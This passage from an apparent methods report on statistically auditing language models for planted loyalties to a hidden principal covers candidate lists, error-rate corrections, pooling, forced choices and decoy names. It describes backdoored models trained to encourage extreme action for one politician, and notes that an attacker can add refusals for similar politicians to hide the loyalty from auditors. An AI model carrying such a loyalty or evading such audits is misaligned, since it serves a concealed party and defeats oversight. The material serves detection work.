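The closest precedent for such a search comes from labor economics. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large companies to find out which discriminated against Black applicants. They applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, every one in a different county. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name.

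Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. Kline and colleagues tested each company separately by calculating the gap for each job and running a paired test across the jobs. The jobs play the same role as templates in a name-swap audit. The p-values were below 5% for 31 companies, compared with the five or six expected by chance.

They then estimated the share of companies that did not discriminate. P-values from innocent companies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so most of the high ones should come from such companies. If no company discriminated, about 49 of the 108 p-values would be above 0.55. The actual number was 19, which suggests that at most 39% of the companies were innocent. This estimate leads to a q-value for each company, which estimates the false discovery rate if everyone with that p-value or a lower one is flagged:

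*q* = *p* × (estimated share of innocent companies) / (share of companies with a p-value this low)

For the company with the 23rd-lowest p-value, this is 0.0257 × 0.391 / (23/108), or 4.7%. Kline and colleagues concluded that 23 companies discriminated and expected about one of them at most to be a false discovery. The p-values they list also show how many companies the other procedures would have flagged:

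| Rule | Companies flagged |
|---|---|
| p-value below 5%, no correction | 31 |
| q-value below 5% | 23 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 15 |
| Bonferroni or Holm at 5% | 2 |

Benjamini-Hochberg flags fewer companies than the q-value because it allows for all 108 being innocent. The q-value's advantage depends on the estimated share of innocent companies. Other ways of estimating that share or calculating the p-values flagged between 20 and 35 companies. For discrimination by sex, where the estimated share was as high as 83%, only one company had a q-value below 5%. In a search for one principal among 2,400 candidates, the share is almost 100%, so the q-value offers no advantage over Benjamini-Hochberg.

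Kline and colleagues did not name the 23 companies in their article. They presented the list as a way for regulators to choose whom to investigate, and estimated that these companies accounted for about 37% of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. A follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), points out that job seekers can't avoid biased employers without knowing who they are. It grades companies and reports an error rate, modeled on the false discovery rate, for those grades.

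The right list also depends on what the regulator values. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) reanalyzes the same 108 companies for a regulator who cares about the size of the gap, not only whether one exists. Its method confidently selects 17 companies for investigation, while an earlier method selects six.

### Tests that share templates or comparison names

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but the tests in a name-swap audit are related. If the auditor compares every candidate with a single reference name, and that name happens to do badly, all the candidates look favored at once.

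*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that the procedure still works under a form of positive dependence that covers comparisons of many treatments with a single control. The proof also applies to yes-or-no data and to composite null hypotheses, such as a gap of at most five points.

The guarantee applies to an average, and dependence can make individual audits vary widely around it. If an auditor compares all 2,399 innocent candidates with one name, using the same number of queries for each and an uncorrected 5% test, the average number of false flags is still about 120. But half of such audits would produce fewer than 25, and one in 20 would produce about 600 or more. Comparing each candidate with the average of 100 names instead keeps the number between about 80 and 165 in most audits. *A Dimension-Free Bound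 on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) reviews research that found the same pattern under weak dependence, which mainly affects how much the share of false discoveries varies.

Negative dependence is harder to rule out. A template that leads the model to favor one presidential candidate might lead it to disfavor the opponent. Using the other candidates on the list as the comparison group also creates negative correlations, because one candidate's high score lowers everyone else's gap. With 2,400 candidates, these correlations are only about −0.0004.

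The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is also not guaranteed to control the false discovery rate for two-sided tests, which check for both favoritism and hostility. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) proves that the rate can exceed the target level when such tests are correlated and the data are normally distributed, contrary to what earlier researchers conjectured. An auditor who only wants to know whom the model favors should use one-sided tests.

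Benjamini and Yekutieli also provide a correction that works under any dependence. It divides the desired false discovery rate by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*

For 2,400 candidates this sum is about 8.4, so the auditor must run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at about 1.2% to guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 10%. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) explains that without the correction, worst-case dependence increases the error rate by a factor that grows with the logarithm of *m*. Dependence that extreme is rare in practice, and *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) says the correction is often too conservative and substantially reduces power.

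In the example, the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction raises the number of queries needed per candidate from 350 to about 480 for a bloc of 50, and from 570 to about 690 for a single principal. Bonferroni at 5% needs fewer queries than that for a single principal. Bonferroni and Holm are also valid under any dependence between tests, so an auditor who expects a single principal gains nothing from using Benjamini-Yekutieli.

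### Small variance mistakes at strict cutoffs

Dependence among responses to the same template is more dangerous than dependence between candidates. Suppose the auditor spreads the 610 queries per candidate over 20 templates, with about 30 repeats each, and gaps vary between templates with a standard deviation of ten points. The true standard error of a candidate's gap is then 3.0 points, but treating all responses as independent would give 2.0.

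At the usual 5% level, this mistake raises the false positive rate to 13%, a factor of 2.7. At the Bonferroni cutoff, it raises the rate by a factor of about 130, so an auditor who expects 0.05 false accusations on average gets between six and seven. The increase is so large because a gap that appears to be 4.1 standard errors is actually 2.8, and gaps of that size are far more common among innocent candidates.

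With the correct standard error, the cutoff for the measured gap rises from 8.3 points to 12.2. The audit then has only about a 23% chance of detecting the principal's true gap of ten points. Even unlimited repeats of the same 20 templates would raise this chance to only about 65%. Adding templates works much better, and 142 templates with five repeats each (710 queries per candidate) are enough for 80% power.

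If the auditor has to estimate the between-template variance separately for each candidate from the same 20 templates, the cutoff rises from 4.1 to 5.3 standard errors and the power drops below 10%. Pooling the estimates from all 2,400 candidates largely solves this problem if the variance is similar for every name. If the variance is larger for famous names than for obscure ones, the pooled estimate will be too small for the famous names and the audit will flag too many of them.

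### Counting the tests

So far the family has consisted of one test per candidate, but an audit can easily run many more. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe a hiring audit with 90 tests, one for each combination of nine fairness measures and ten versions of each applicant's profile. They corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure but still reported borderline findings, including one for the neutral version, to which they had added no demographic information.

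Elbouanani and colleagues audited 2,412 names. Testing each name separately for every combination of model, language, task and instructions would take about 1.85 million tests, and at the 5% level an analyst could expect more than 90,000 false positives. In the running example, correcting for that many tests would raise the requirement only from 610 queries per test to about 990, though each combination would need its own queries.

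Uncounted tests are the greater danger. Suppose an auditor runs the whole search in three languages and on four tasks, each time with a family-wise error rate of 5%, and reports only the combination that flagged someone. If the 12 searches are independent, the probability of at least one false accusation is 46%. The auditor can avoid this by averaging each candidate's results over languages and tasks before testing, which keeps the number of tests at 2,400. But averaging can hide a loyalty that appears in only one language, so an auditor who suspects one should test the combinations separately and correct for all of them.

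Splitting the list has a similar effect. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the false discovery rate separately in several large families generally controls it overall, unless the families contain only true null hypotheses. A search for one principal falls under this exception. If the auditor tests people, parties, companies and states as four families at 10% each, at least three of them contain no one who is favored. A clean model has a 34% chance of at least one false accusation.

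Pre-registration makes it harder to leave tests out. Before querying the model, the auditor publishes the candidates, templates, languages, measures, minimum gap and correction method. Finke and Casper did this for their audit of seven companies' models. They chose the companies by how widely customers used their models, how many models they offered and how much news coverage they received. They also chose the 21 models and the stories, then registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting any responses.

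They applied Holm's procedure to their seven null hypotheses. OpenAI's p-value of two in a million was the fourth-lowest, so the procedure multiplied it by four, the number of hypotheses not yet rejected. The result, eight in a million, was still far below 5%. Google had the lowest p-value of the remaining three companies, and the correction raised it from 0.11 to 0.34.

After seeing the results, Finke and Casper also estimated each model's partiality separately. They reported confidence intervals but no p-values, because they had not registered this analysis. Nine of the models came from the three companies that showed no overall effect. If all nine were neutral and their intervals independent, at least one interval would exclude zero 37% of the time. The interval for one of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, ran from −0.046 to −0.005. Taken alone, it would suggest that the model is harder on Google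 than on other companies, but the chance of such a result among nine neutral models is a reason for caution.

The registration contained two mistakes. Its scoring instructions reversed the scale for two of the 25 templates, and its text described the tests as both one-sided and two-sided. Finke and Casper disclosed both problems, corrected the scores and reported the two-sided results, which are more conservative. The same companies would have been significant at the 5% level with one-sided tests.

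They had also not stated how many times they would shuffle the data, though the registered code used 2,000 shuffles by default. With 2,000 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0005. That is low enough for seven hypotheses but not for 2,400, for which a Bonferroni correction requires at least 48,000 shuffles per candidate. The million shuffles that Finke and Casper eventually used would have been enough.

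The registration should also specify the exact version of the model and the dates of the audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a 13-month fairness audit that used 248,400 calls to commercial models. Over those months, providers retired two of the models, removed another and changed a fourth without changing its name. The measured bias persisted in the successors, but a loyalty planted in one version might not. An auditor who plans to test every new version must also either divide the error rate among the versions or state that it applies to each one separately.

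## Choosing, weighting and grouping the candidates

An audit can identify a principal only if the principal is on its list, no matter how many queries it runs. But at 610 queries per candidate, adding a name takes 610 queries for that name and about 60 more spread over the rest of the list, because the Bonferroni cutoff becomes slightly stricter for every candidate.

If the auditor can run only 1.46 million queries in total, doubling the list to 4,800 names leaves about 305 queries per name. The probability of detecting a principal on the list then falls from 80% to 22%. Even a longer list that is certain to include the principal is better only if the shorter list has less than about a 28% chance of including the principal.

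### Where the names come from

Public registers, such as lists of heads of state, legislators, ministries and listed companies, are the easiest source of candidates. Such lists can contain thousands of names, as with Elbouanani and colleagues' 2,412 names and Buyl and colleagues' 3,991 political figures. An auditor who uses a register can't be accused of choosing names to suit a theory, but registers omit people whose power is informal, such as a president's adviser or the private owner of an investment fund.

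A threat model starts from who could plant a loyalty and who would gain from it. Lamerton and Roger recommend using one to decide which candidates to test first. An auditor can use it to add an adviser or an investor to the list and to remove thousands of legislators with no plausible access to the model's training. But the threat model reflects the auditor's assumptions, and an attacker who knows them can choose a principal the auditor would consider implausible.

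An auditing agent can propose names after talking to the suspect model, much as the investigator in *AuditBench* proposed its guesses. This could turn up a principal no human had thought of. But a model pressed to confess may name someone at random. Lamerton and Roger warned their judge model that models in such audits often invent hidden objectives they were never trained to have. A name from a confession should therefore go on the list, but the confession shouldn't count as evidence that the model favors that person.

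Since these sources miss different people, a sensible auditor combines them and fixes the list before the main audit begins.

### One party under several names

A model loyal to a head of government could favor that person when a prompt contains their name, a nickname, the title of the office or a description such as "the leader of the ruling party". Suppose each of the 2,400 candidates has four such aliases. The auditor can divide each candidate's 610 queries among the aliases and average the results. This works well if the model favors all four equally. If it favors only one, the average gap shrinks from ten points to 2.5, and the auditor needs 16 times as many queries, or nearly 9,800 per candidate.

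Testing each alias separately means 9,600 tests, and the stricter cutoff raises the requirement to about 690 queries per alias, or 2,760 per candidate. This takes more queries than averaging if the loyalty covers every alias, but far fewer if it covers only one. A compromise is to average the aliases that the model almost certainly treats as equivalent, such as a name with and without a middle initial, and to test the office separately.

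The accusation also depends on whether the model favors a person or an office. If it favors "the president" and the current president by name, but not the previous one, either the office or its current holder could be the principal. Testing the title with different holders' names can help separate the two, though training data that end before an election may not show who holds the office now. The auditor should also compare titles with titles and names with names, because a model may treat "the president of France" more formally than any named individual.

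### Sharing the error rate unevenly

The Bonferroni procedure gives all 2,400 candidates an equal share of the 5% error rate, even if the auditor considers some of them far more likely to be the principal. Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, develop an alternative that goes back to Holm:

1. Give each candidate a positive weight, with larger weights for likelier principals, so that the weights average one.
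2. Divide each candidate's p-value by its weight.
3. Apply the Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the results.

With Bonferroni, a candidate with weight *w* has a cutoff of *w* × 0.05/2,400. The cutoffs still add up to 5% because the weights average one, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5% even if the weights are badly chosen.

The method suits genetics, where researchers may test a million markers for a link to a disease. Earlier family studies often link the disease to broad regions of the genome, which is too imprecise to identify a particular marker but precise enough to set weights. A threat model gives an auditor the same kind of information.

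The table shows the probability of detecting the principal under four ways of sharing the 5%. With 420 queries per candidate and equal shares, this probability is 50%.

| Share of the error rate | 420 queries, principal is a suspect | 420 queries, principal is not a suspect | 610 queries, principal is a suspect | 610 queries, principal is not a suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 2,400 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
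| 10% to 10 suspects | 79% | 49% | 95% | 79% |
| 50% to 100 suspects | 73% | 44% | 93% | 76% |
| 90% to 25 suspects | 88% | 31% | 98% | 63% |

In the second row, each suspect has a weight of 24 and everyone else has a weight of about 0.9. The weights raise power a great deal if the principal is among the ten suspects, and lower it by about one percentage point otherwise. Roeder and Wasserman (2009) prove in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* that this asymmetry holds whenever a few weights are large and the rest stay close to one. In the simulations by Genovese and colleagues, even completely wrong weights did not seriously reduce power.

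The last row is much riskier. With 610 queries, it is worthwhile only if there is at least about a one in two chance that the principal is among the 25 suspects. For the 100 suspects in the third row, a one in four chance is enough. An auditor who leaves a name off the list in effect gives it a weight of zero, so the test cannot identify the principal if that name is the right one.

If the auditor expects different gaps for different candidates, the best weight for each is

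*w* = (*m*/α) × P(*Z* > ξ/2 + *c*/ξ)

where *m* is the number of candidates, α is the family-wise error rate, *Z* is a standard normal variable, ξ is the expected gap in standard errors, and *c* is a constant that makes the weights average one. The weight is highest for gaps of intermediate size. A candidate with a huge gap will pass any reasonable cutoff and one with a tiny gap will seldom pass, so neither benefits much from a larger share.

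The auditor has to fix the weights before seeing the p-values. Otherwise the auditor could give nearly all the weight to the candidate with the lowest p-value, which would raise that candidate's cutoff to almost 5%. The lowest of 2,400 p-values is almost always below that, so the audit would flag a candidate even if the model favored no one. But the weights can come from other data. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* notes that weights may depend on data if they are e-values independent of the p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. An auditor could calculate the e-values from a pilot study and the p-values from new queries.

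Unequal weights also make the risk of a false accusation unequal. In the third row of the table, an innocent suspect has a one in 4,000 chance of being falsely accused, compared with one in 92,000 for someone who is not a suspect. The auditor should therefore be able to defend the reasons for putting each person on the list of suspects, especially if one of those reasons is nationality.

### Is anyone favored?

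An auditor may first want to know whether the model favors anyone at all. Evidence too weak to identify any one favored candidate can still show, when combined across candidates, that the model favors someone. For each candidate, the auditor divides the measured gap by its standard error to get a *z*-score. One test uses only the largest *z*-score, as Bonferroni does. Another squares all 2,400 *z*-scores and adds them up. If the model favors no one, this sum averages 2,400 with a standard deviation of about 69, and it exceeds 2,515 only 5% of the time.

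| Favored candidates | True gap of each, in standard errors | Detected by the largest *z*-score | Detected by the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 83% | 10% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 69% | 55% |
| 50 | 2 | 62% | 87% |
| 240 | 1 | 24% | 95% |

A lone principal with a gap of five standard errors adds about 25 to the sum of squared gaps, which is hard to distinguish from the sum's random variation. The gap has to be about 13 standard errors for the sum to detect a lone principal with 80% probability. If the gap is ten percentage points, that takes about 4,400 queries per candidate instead of 610. A bloc of 240 candidates, each with a gap of one standard error (two percentage points after 610 queries), adds 240 to the sum, though few of them stand out individually.

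An auditor who detects the bloc still won't know who belongs to it. Of the 240 candidates with the highest *z*-scores, only about a third would really be favored. The result would justify examining the training data or running more queries, but not naming any candidate as favored.

Factors other than favoritism can also easily inflate the sum of squares. If the auditor underestimates every standard error by 2.5%, a clean model fails the test more than half the time. Hostility toward a candidate and ordinary popularity both raise the sum as much as favoritism does. With real names, the test therefore makes sense only for differences between the suspect model and a reference model, and only if the standard errors allow for the usual differences between two models.

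### Higher criticism

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study a test for cases between a lone principal and a large bloc. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist proud of finding 11 significant results in 250 tests. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. For *m* tests at significance level α, the score is

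HC = √*m* × (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

In the example with 240 weakly favored candidates, about 170 of the 2,400 tests will be significant at the 5% level, compared with 120 expected by chance. The score is about 4.7.

Donoho and Jin calculate the score at many significance levels and take the highest. This gives a clean model more chances to score high, so the threshold has to be higher than for a single level. Their approximation gives a threshold of about 3.4 for 2,400 candidates and a 5% false alarm rate. They also recommend ignoring p-values below 1/*m* when choosing the level, because the smallest p-value can produce a very high score by luck. This makes the test more stable but nearly unable to detect a lone principal, who adds only about one to the score.

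The theory gives the limits of any test on very long lists. Suppose that a fraction *m*^(−β) of the *m* candidates is favored, each with a gap of √(2*r* ln *m*) standard errors. Higher criticism detects the favoritism with a probability that approaches one as the list grows if *r* is above the following boundary, and no test can do so if *r* is below it.

| How rare favored candidates are | Detection boundary for *r* |
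|---|---|
| 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4 | β − 1/2 |
| 3/4 < β < 1 | (1 − √(1 − β))² |

For 2,400 candidates, the boundary is at a gap of about 1.3 standard errors if 20 are favored and 2.8 if two are, and it approaches 3.9 if only one is. Higher criticism can be used without knowing in advance how many candidates are favored or by how much. In theory, it has an advantage over the largest *z*-score when between about seven and 49 are favored. With fewer than seven, the two have the same boundary.

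A list of 2,400 candidates is too short for these limits to be good guides. All three tests would usually miss twenty candidates with gaps of 1.3 standard errors, and detecting a lone principal with 80% power requires a gap of 4.9 standard errors. Donoho and Jin's simulation used a million tests, of which 1,000 had a gap of about two standard errors. Favored candidates are also unlikely to have equal gaps. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews research showing that variation in effect size can considerably change what is detectable.

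An auditor who doesn't know whether to expect one principal or a bloc can use the largest *z*-score and higher criticism together, each with a 2.5% false alarm rate. This only slightly raises the number of queries needed to detect a lone principal, from 610 to about 650 per candidate.

### From a party to its members

If the auditor suspects that the model favors a whole group, testing groups before individuals can greatly reduce the number of queries. Suppose the 2,400 candidates belong to 60 political parties with 40 members each, and the model favors every member of one party by ten points. The auditor can pool each party's results and test only 60 averages. This takes about 400 queries per party, or ten per member, for a total of 24,000 instead of the 1.46 million needed to test every candidate individually. The auditor would then test the members of any flagged party individually.

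If the model favors only one of the 40 members, the party's average gap is a quarter of a point. Detecting a gap that small takes about 38 million queries, far more than testing everyone individually would take. In a party this size, averaging takes fewer queries than individual testing when the model favors more than about five members.

Alternatively, the auditor can put the party's name in the templates. This needs few queries, but it works only if a loyalty to one politician also improves the model's treatment of the party. An auditor who tests both parties and individual politicians should divide the error rate between the two levels and report a flagged party as a finding about the party, not about its leader.

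### Several names in one prompt

Putting several candidates in the same prompt can also save queries. The idea comes from the economist Robert Dorfman, who in 1943 proposed a cheaper way to screen American recruits for syphilis. A laboratory could mix blood samples from many recruits and test the mixture. A negative result would clear all of them, so the laboratory would need to test recruits individually only when their mixture tested positive.

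Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) show in *Group Testing* that if you test people in pools and then test each member of the positive pools, the best pool size is √(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of people and *k* the number infected. This takes at most 2√(*nk*) tests. With one infection among 2,400 people, that is 98 tests, using pools of 49. Repeatedly splitting a positive pool in half finds the infected person in about 12 tests. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 12, because 11 yes-or-no results can distinguish only 2,048 possibilities.

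These savings depend on a nearly perfect test. One response from a language model reveals very little, because the model answers yes to ordinary donors half the time. Even if a pool containing the principal kept the full ten-point gap, each query would provide at most about 0.007 bits, and finding the principal among 2,400 candidates would take at least 1,500 queries. That is still about a thousandth of the number needed to test everyone individually.

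But the gap will probably shrink when names are pooled. Aldridge and colleagues mention that healthy blood can dilute an infected sample until the test misses it, and *Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime* (2021) finds that the best pool size depends on how strong this effect is. Names that share a prompt can dilute one another in the same way. With *s* names in each prompt, the auditor has 1/*s* as many pools to test, but the number of queries per pool grows with the square of the factor by which the gap shrinks. Pooling therefore saves queries only if that factor is smaller than √*s*. With four names per prompt, the principal's ten-point gap has to stay above five points. If it shrinks in proportion to the number of names, to 2.5 points, pooling multiplies the total number of queries by about four.

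Pooled names can also interfere with one another in ways that pooled blood samples do not. Suppose a template asks whether a museum should accept a joint donation from ten donors, and one of them is a notorious arms dealer. The model may answer no regardless of who the other nine are. If 5% of the names on the list have this effect, about 40% of random pools of ten will contain at least one. A strange combination of donors can also make the prompt look like a test.

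Pooling also requires that positives be rare. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that when more than about 37% of the items are positive, no error-free method can beat testing each one separately. If the null hypothesis is exact equality, any slight advantage counts as a positive, and about half of all names have one, so pooling would be useless even with a perfect test.

### Choosing between two names

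A prompt can ask the model to choose between two names or rank several, instead of asking for one decision about a whole group. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choices to study what 23 language models prefer. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact, and asked the models which of two events they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

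To turn the choices into scores, they assumed that each option's value to the model varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single scale like this makes sense only if preferences are reasonably consistent. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1% of the time.

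With 2,400 names, the method would produce nearly 2.9 million pairs. To avoid asking about every pair, Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection of pairs in which every option appears equally often, and estimate the scores. They then choose new pairs of options that have close estimated scores and have appeared in few comparisons so far, query those pairs and estimate the scores again. For the same number of queries, this was more accurate than choosing pairs at random.

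That rule is designed to rank the whole list, which an auditor does not need. Most close pairs will be of ordinary candidates from the crowded middle of the list, and knowing which of the two ranks higher does not help to find the principal.

Each choice provides information about two names, but random variation in both names' values affects the answer. Suppose the model answers yes to a donor if the donor's value exceeds a fixed threshold, and that this produces the usual rates of 50% and 60%. Under the formula above, the model would choose the principal over an ordinary candidate only 57.1% of the time. Each candidate would then have to appear in about 1,210 comparisons instead of 610 separate queries. Since each comparison includes two candidates, the total number of queries would be about the same.

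An order effect as strong as the largest that Bhetwal and colleagues found would multiply the number of queries needed to detect a ten-point preference by about 35, even if the auditor asks in both orders. Putting two favored candidates in the same prompt also hides part of their bloc's advantage, because they compete with each other.

Direct comparison can still be useful if the model gives nearly everyone the same answer in separate prompts. If it approves 99% of donations, the principal's approval rate can hardly be higher, but a forced choice can still reveal a preference. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to estimate that GPT-4o would trade the lives of roughly ten Christians for that of one atheist. They also found that two OpenAI models ranked a set of events similarly across seven languages and several changes of wording. This is limited evidence for an audit, because a kayak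 and an asteroid impact are much easier to rank consistently than two similar politicians. The auditor can measure the gap with one, two and several names per prompt in a pilot study and use whichever design needs the fewest queries.

### When a loyalty leaks to similar names

All group methods would work better if a model's loyalty to one person also affected how it treated similar people. An auditor could then test a few politicians from each camp and search further wherever something looked odd. Lamerton and Roger provide a test of whether this happens, because they trained one version of their 7B model differently from the rest.

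The researchers trained their main models partly on conversations in which the user wanted to take extreme action for a politician other than the principal and the model refused. They trained the other version, Positive-Only, only on conversations in which the model helped the principal's supporters. They tested all the models on 100 new conversations about eight other politicians. The Positive-Only model encouraged the user in 19 of them, a principal selectivity of 81%. Each main model did so at most once, a selectivity of 99% to 100%.

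| Other politician | Conversations with loyal behavior (Positive-Only model) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 9 of 17 | 53% |
| B2 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| B3 | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| B4 | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| B5 | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| B6 | 2 of 23 | 9% |
| B7 | 1 of 14 | 7% |
| B8 | 0 of 11 | 0% |

Lamerton and Roger report that the politicians near the top of this table resemble the principal politically, and conclude that the model learned a loyalty to a type of politician. The data clearly support this only for B1. A difference as large as the one between B1 and the other seven combined would arise by chance about once in 2,000 times, or once in 250 after allowing for the fact that B1 was singled out because it scored highest of the eight. The differences among the other seven could easily be due to chance. The researchers also checked ten of the conversations about other politicians that the judge model had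 marked as loyal and found that three were not, so the true total is probably closer to 13 in 100 than 19.

With leakage of 13%, an auditor who knew the activation condition would need about 23 conversations about other politicians for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior, or about six with B1. The main models and the three versions trained on diluted data produced one case in 600 conversations. At that rate, the auditor would need about 1,800 conversations, and a single case would prove little. Testing similar names can therefore expose a careless attacker, but an attacker can remove almost all of the leakage by adding refusals for similar politicians to the training data.

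Leakage can also lead to a false accusation. If the auditor's list includes B1 but not the principal, a name-swap test of the Positive-Only model could flag B1 with strong statistical evidence. The model does favor B1 over most other politicians, but nobody trained it to serve B1. Before naming anyone, the auditor should add the politicians who most resemble the flagged candidate to the list and test them with new queries.

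## Measuring the false alarm rate with decoys and fresh data

The cutoffs so far assume that an innocent candidate's *z*-score follows the textbook null distribution, a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the real curve is 20% wider, the Bonferroni cutoff of 4.10 lets through an average of 0.76 innocent candidates instead of 0.05, and the probability of at least one false accusation rises from 5% to about 53%.

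Ordinary differences in popularity can widen the curve that much. With 610 queries per candidate, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points. If the true gaps of ordinary names have a standard deviation of just 1.3 points, the *z*-scores spread 20% more than a standard normal distribution.

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, gives four reasons why the textbook curve can be wrong when researchers run thousands of tests. The data may not fit the mathematical assumptions, the groups may differ in ways nobody measured, the measurements behind one test may depend on each other, and the tests may be correlated. One of his examples compares the pass rates of advantaged and disadvantaged students at 3,748 California high schools. The *z*-scores of ordinary schools had a standard deviation of about 1.5, compared with 1 for the textbook curve, and the textbook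 curve produced eight times as many "significant" schools as a curve fitted to the data.

An auditor can measure the null distribution by shuffling names, adding decoys, fitting a curve to the candidates' own scores, or auditing a clean model.

### Shuffling names across responses

To shuffle, the auditor takes all the responses to a template, reassigns the names at random, and recalculates every candidate's gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the gaps get when names have no effect. Like the comparison of whole responses, this assumes that a template's responses are interchangeable if the name makes no difference.

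The weakness is that shuffling tests exact equality. It mixes a popular name's responses with those of other names, so the shuffled gaps don't show any effect of popularity. Efron saw this problem in a study that compared 3,226 genes in two groups of breast cancer patients. Shuffling the patients gave almost exactly the standard normal curve, which has a standard deviation of 1, but the *z*-scores from the unshuffled data had a standard deviation of about 1.5.

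Shuffling individual responses also removes the variation between templates in how much a name matters. In the earlier example with 20 templates, the shuffled gaps would have a standard error of 2.0 points, while the true figure is 3.0. The auditor can avoid this by calculating the candidate's gap in each template and randomly reversing the signs of those gaps. This assumes that an innocent candidate's gaps are as likely to be positive as negative. It also needs at least 16 templates, because 15 allow only 32,768 combinations of signs, too few to reach a p-value of one in 48,000.

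### Decoys made by shuffling

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, turn shuffling into a complete reporting procedure. They want to know which kinds of question a language model gets wrong, so they test yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether the text is long. In a name-swap audit, the candidates would take the place of these properties. The procedure works as follows:

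1. Divide the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, calculate the difference in error rates between discovery questions with and without it.
3. Pick a property at random and shuffle its yes-or-no labels across the questions. The result is a decoy with no real connection to the errors. Make 100 or 200 of these.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%.
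5. Report a property only if the difference has the same direction in the holdout set and is at least ten percentage points there.

For *L* real properties and *K* decoys, the estimate in step 4 is

estimated false share = (*L*/*K*) × (decoys above the threshold) / (real properties above the threshold)

Repantis and colleagues measured how often the procedure reports a false finding by shuffling the model's errors within each set 50,000 times, making new decoys each time. Shuffling removes any real connection between the properties and the errors, so every finding is false. They did this for an artificial task of finding codes in linked tables and for two public question-answering benchmarks, and ran the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% for comparison.

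| Audit | Decoys: any false finding in discovery | Decoys: any confirmed on holdout | Benjamini-Hochberg: any false finding in discovery | Benjamini-Hochberg: any confirmed on holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-finding task, 10 properties | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue, 7 properties | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2, 41 properties | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

Confirmation on held-out data cut false reports by a factor of about three or four. The decoys did worse than Benjamini-Hochberg, mainly because there were too few of them. If none of 100 decoys exceeds a threshold, the estimated false share is zero, even if chance would sometimes produce a difference that large. Raising the number of decoys for LongBench v2 from 100 to 1,000 lowered the rate of false discoveries from 22.6% to 9.8% and of false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%. Shuffled decoys take only computing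 time to make, so an auditor has no reason to use as few as 100.

The procedure also misses most real effects in samples this small. The three audits had 160, 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with those sample sizes, Repantis and colleagues gave one property a real effect of ten percentage points, and the procedure confirmed it 3.3%, 3.7% and 1.5% of the time. The effect had to be about 36 or 37 points in the first two audits, and 46 or 47 in the third, for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time. More data would not fully solve this, because step 5 requires a measured effect of at least ten points, and a true effect of exactly ten points will measure below that about half the time at any sample size. In the running example, the same rule would reject the principal in about half of all audits, so the auditor needs to set the minimum well below the gap they want to detect.

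Confirming findings on holdout data does not preserve the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee either, because the check removes real findings as well as false ones. The proportion of false findings among those that remain could in principle be higher than before.

### Invented names in the candidate list

Shuffling begins after a judge has scored the model's responses, so it can't detect a judge that scores some names more generously. Decoy names go through every step of the audit. The auditor adds invented or obscure names to the list, hides which ones they are from the judge and the analysts, and counts how many the audit flags.

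Chemists who identify proteins by mass spectrometry use the same check. They add protein fragments from a species that cannot be in the sample, and any match to one of these is an error. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, give the correct estimate of the false share of the whole list, decoys included:

estimated false share = *D* × (1 + 1/*r*) / (*T* + *D*)

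Here *D* is the number of decoys flagged, *T* is the number of real candidates flagged, and *r* is the ratio of decoys to real candidates on the list. Suppose an auditor adds 240 decoys to the 2,400 real candidates, so that *r* is 0.1, and the audit flags 20 real candidates and one decoy. The estimate is 1 × 11/21, or 52%, because one false flag among 240 decoys suggests about ten more among the 2,400 real candidates.

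A common mistake is to leave out the 1/*r*, which here would give 5%, only a lower bound. Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published evaluations and found that only three used a valid method. When they applied valid methods to three popular programs for one type of mass spectrometry data, none consistently kept its false discovery rate at the stated level.

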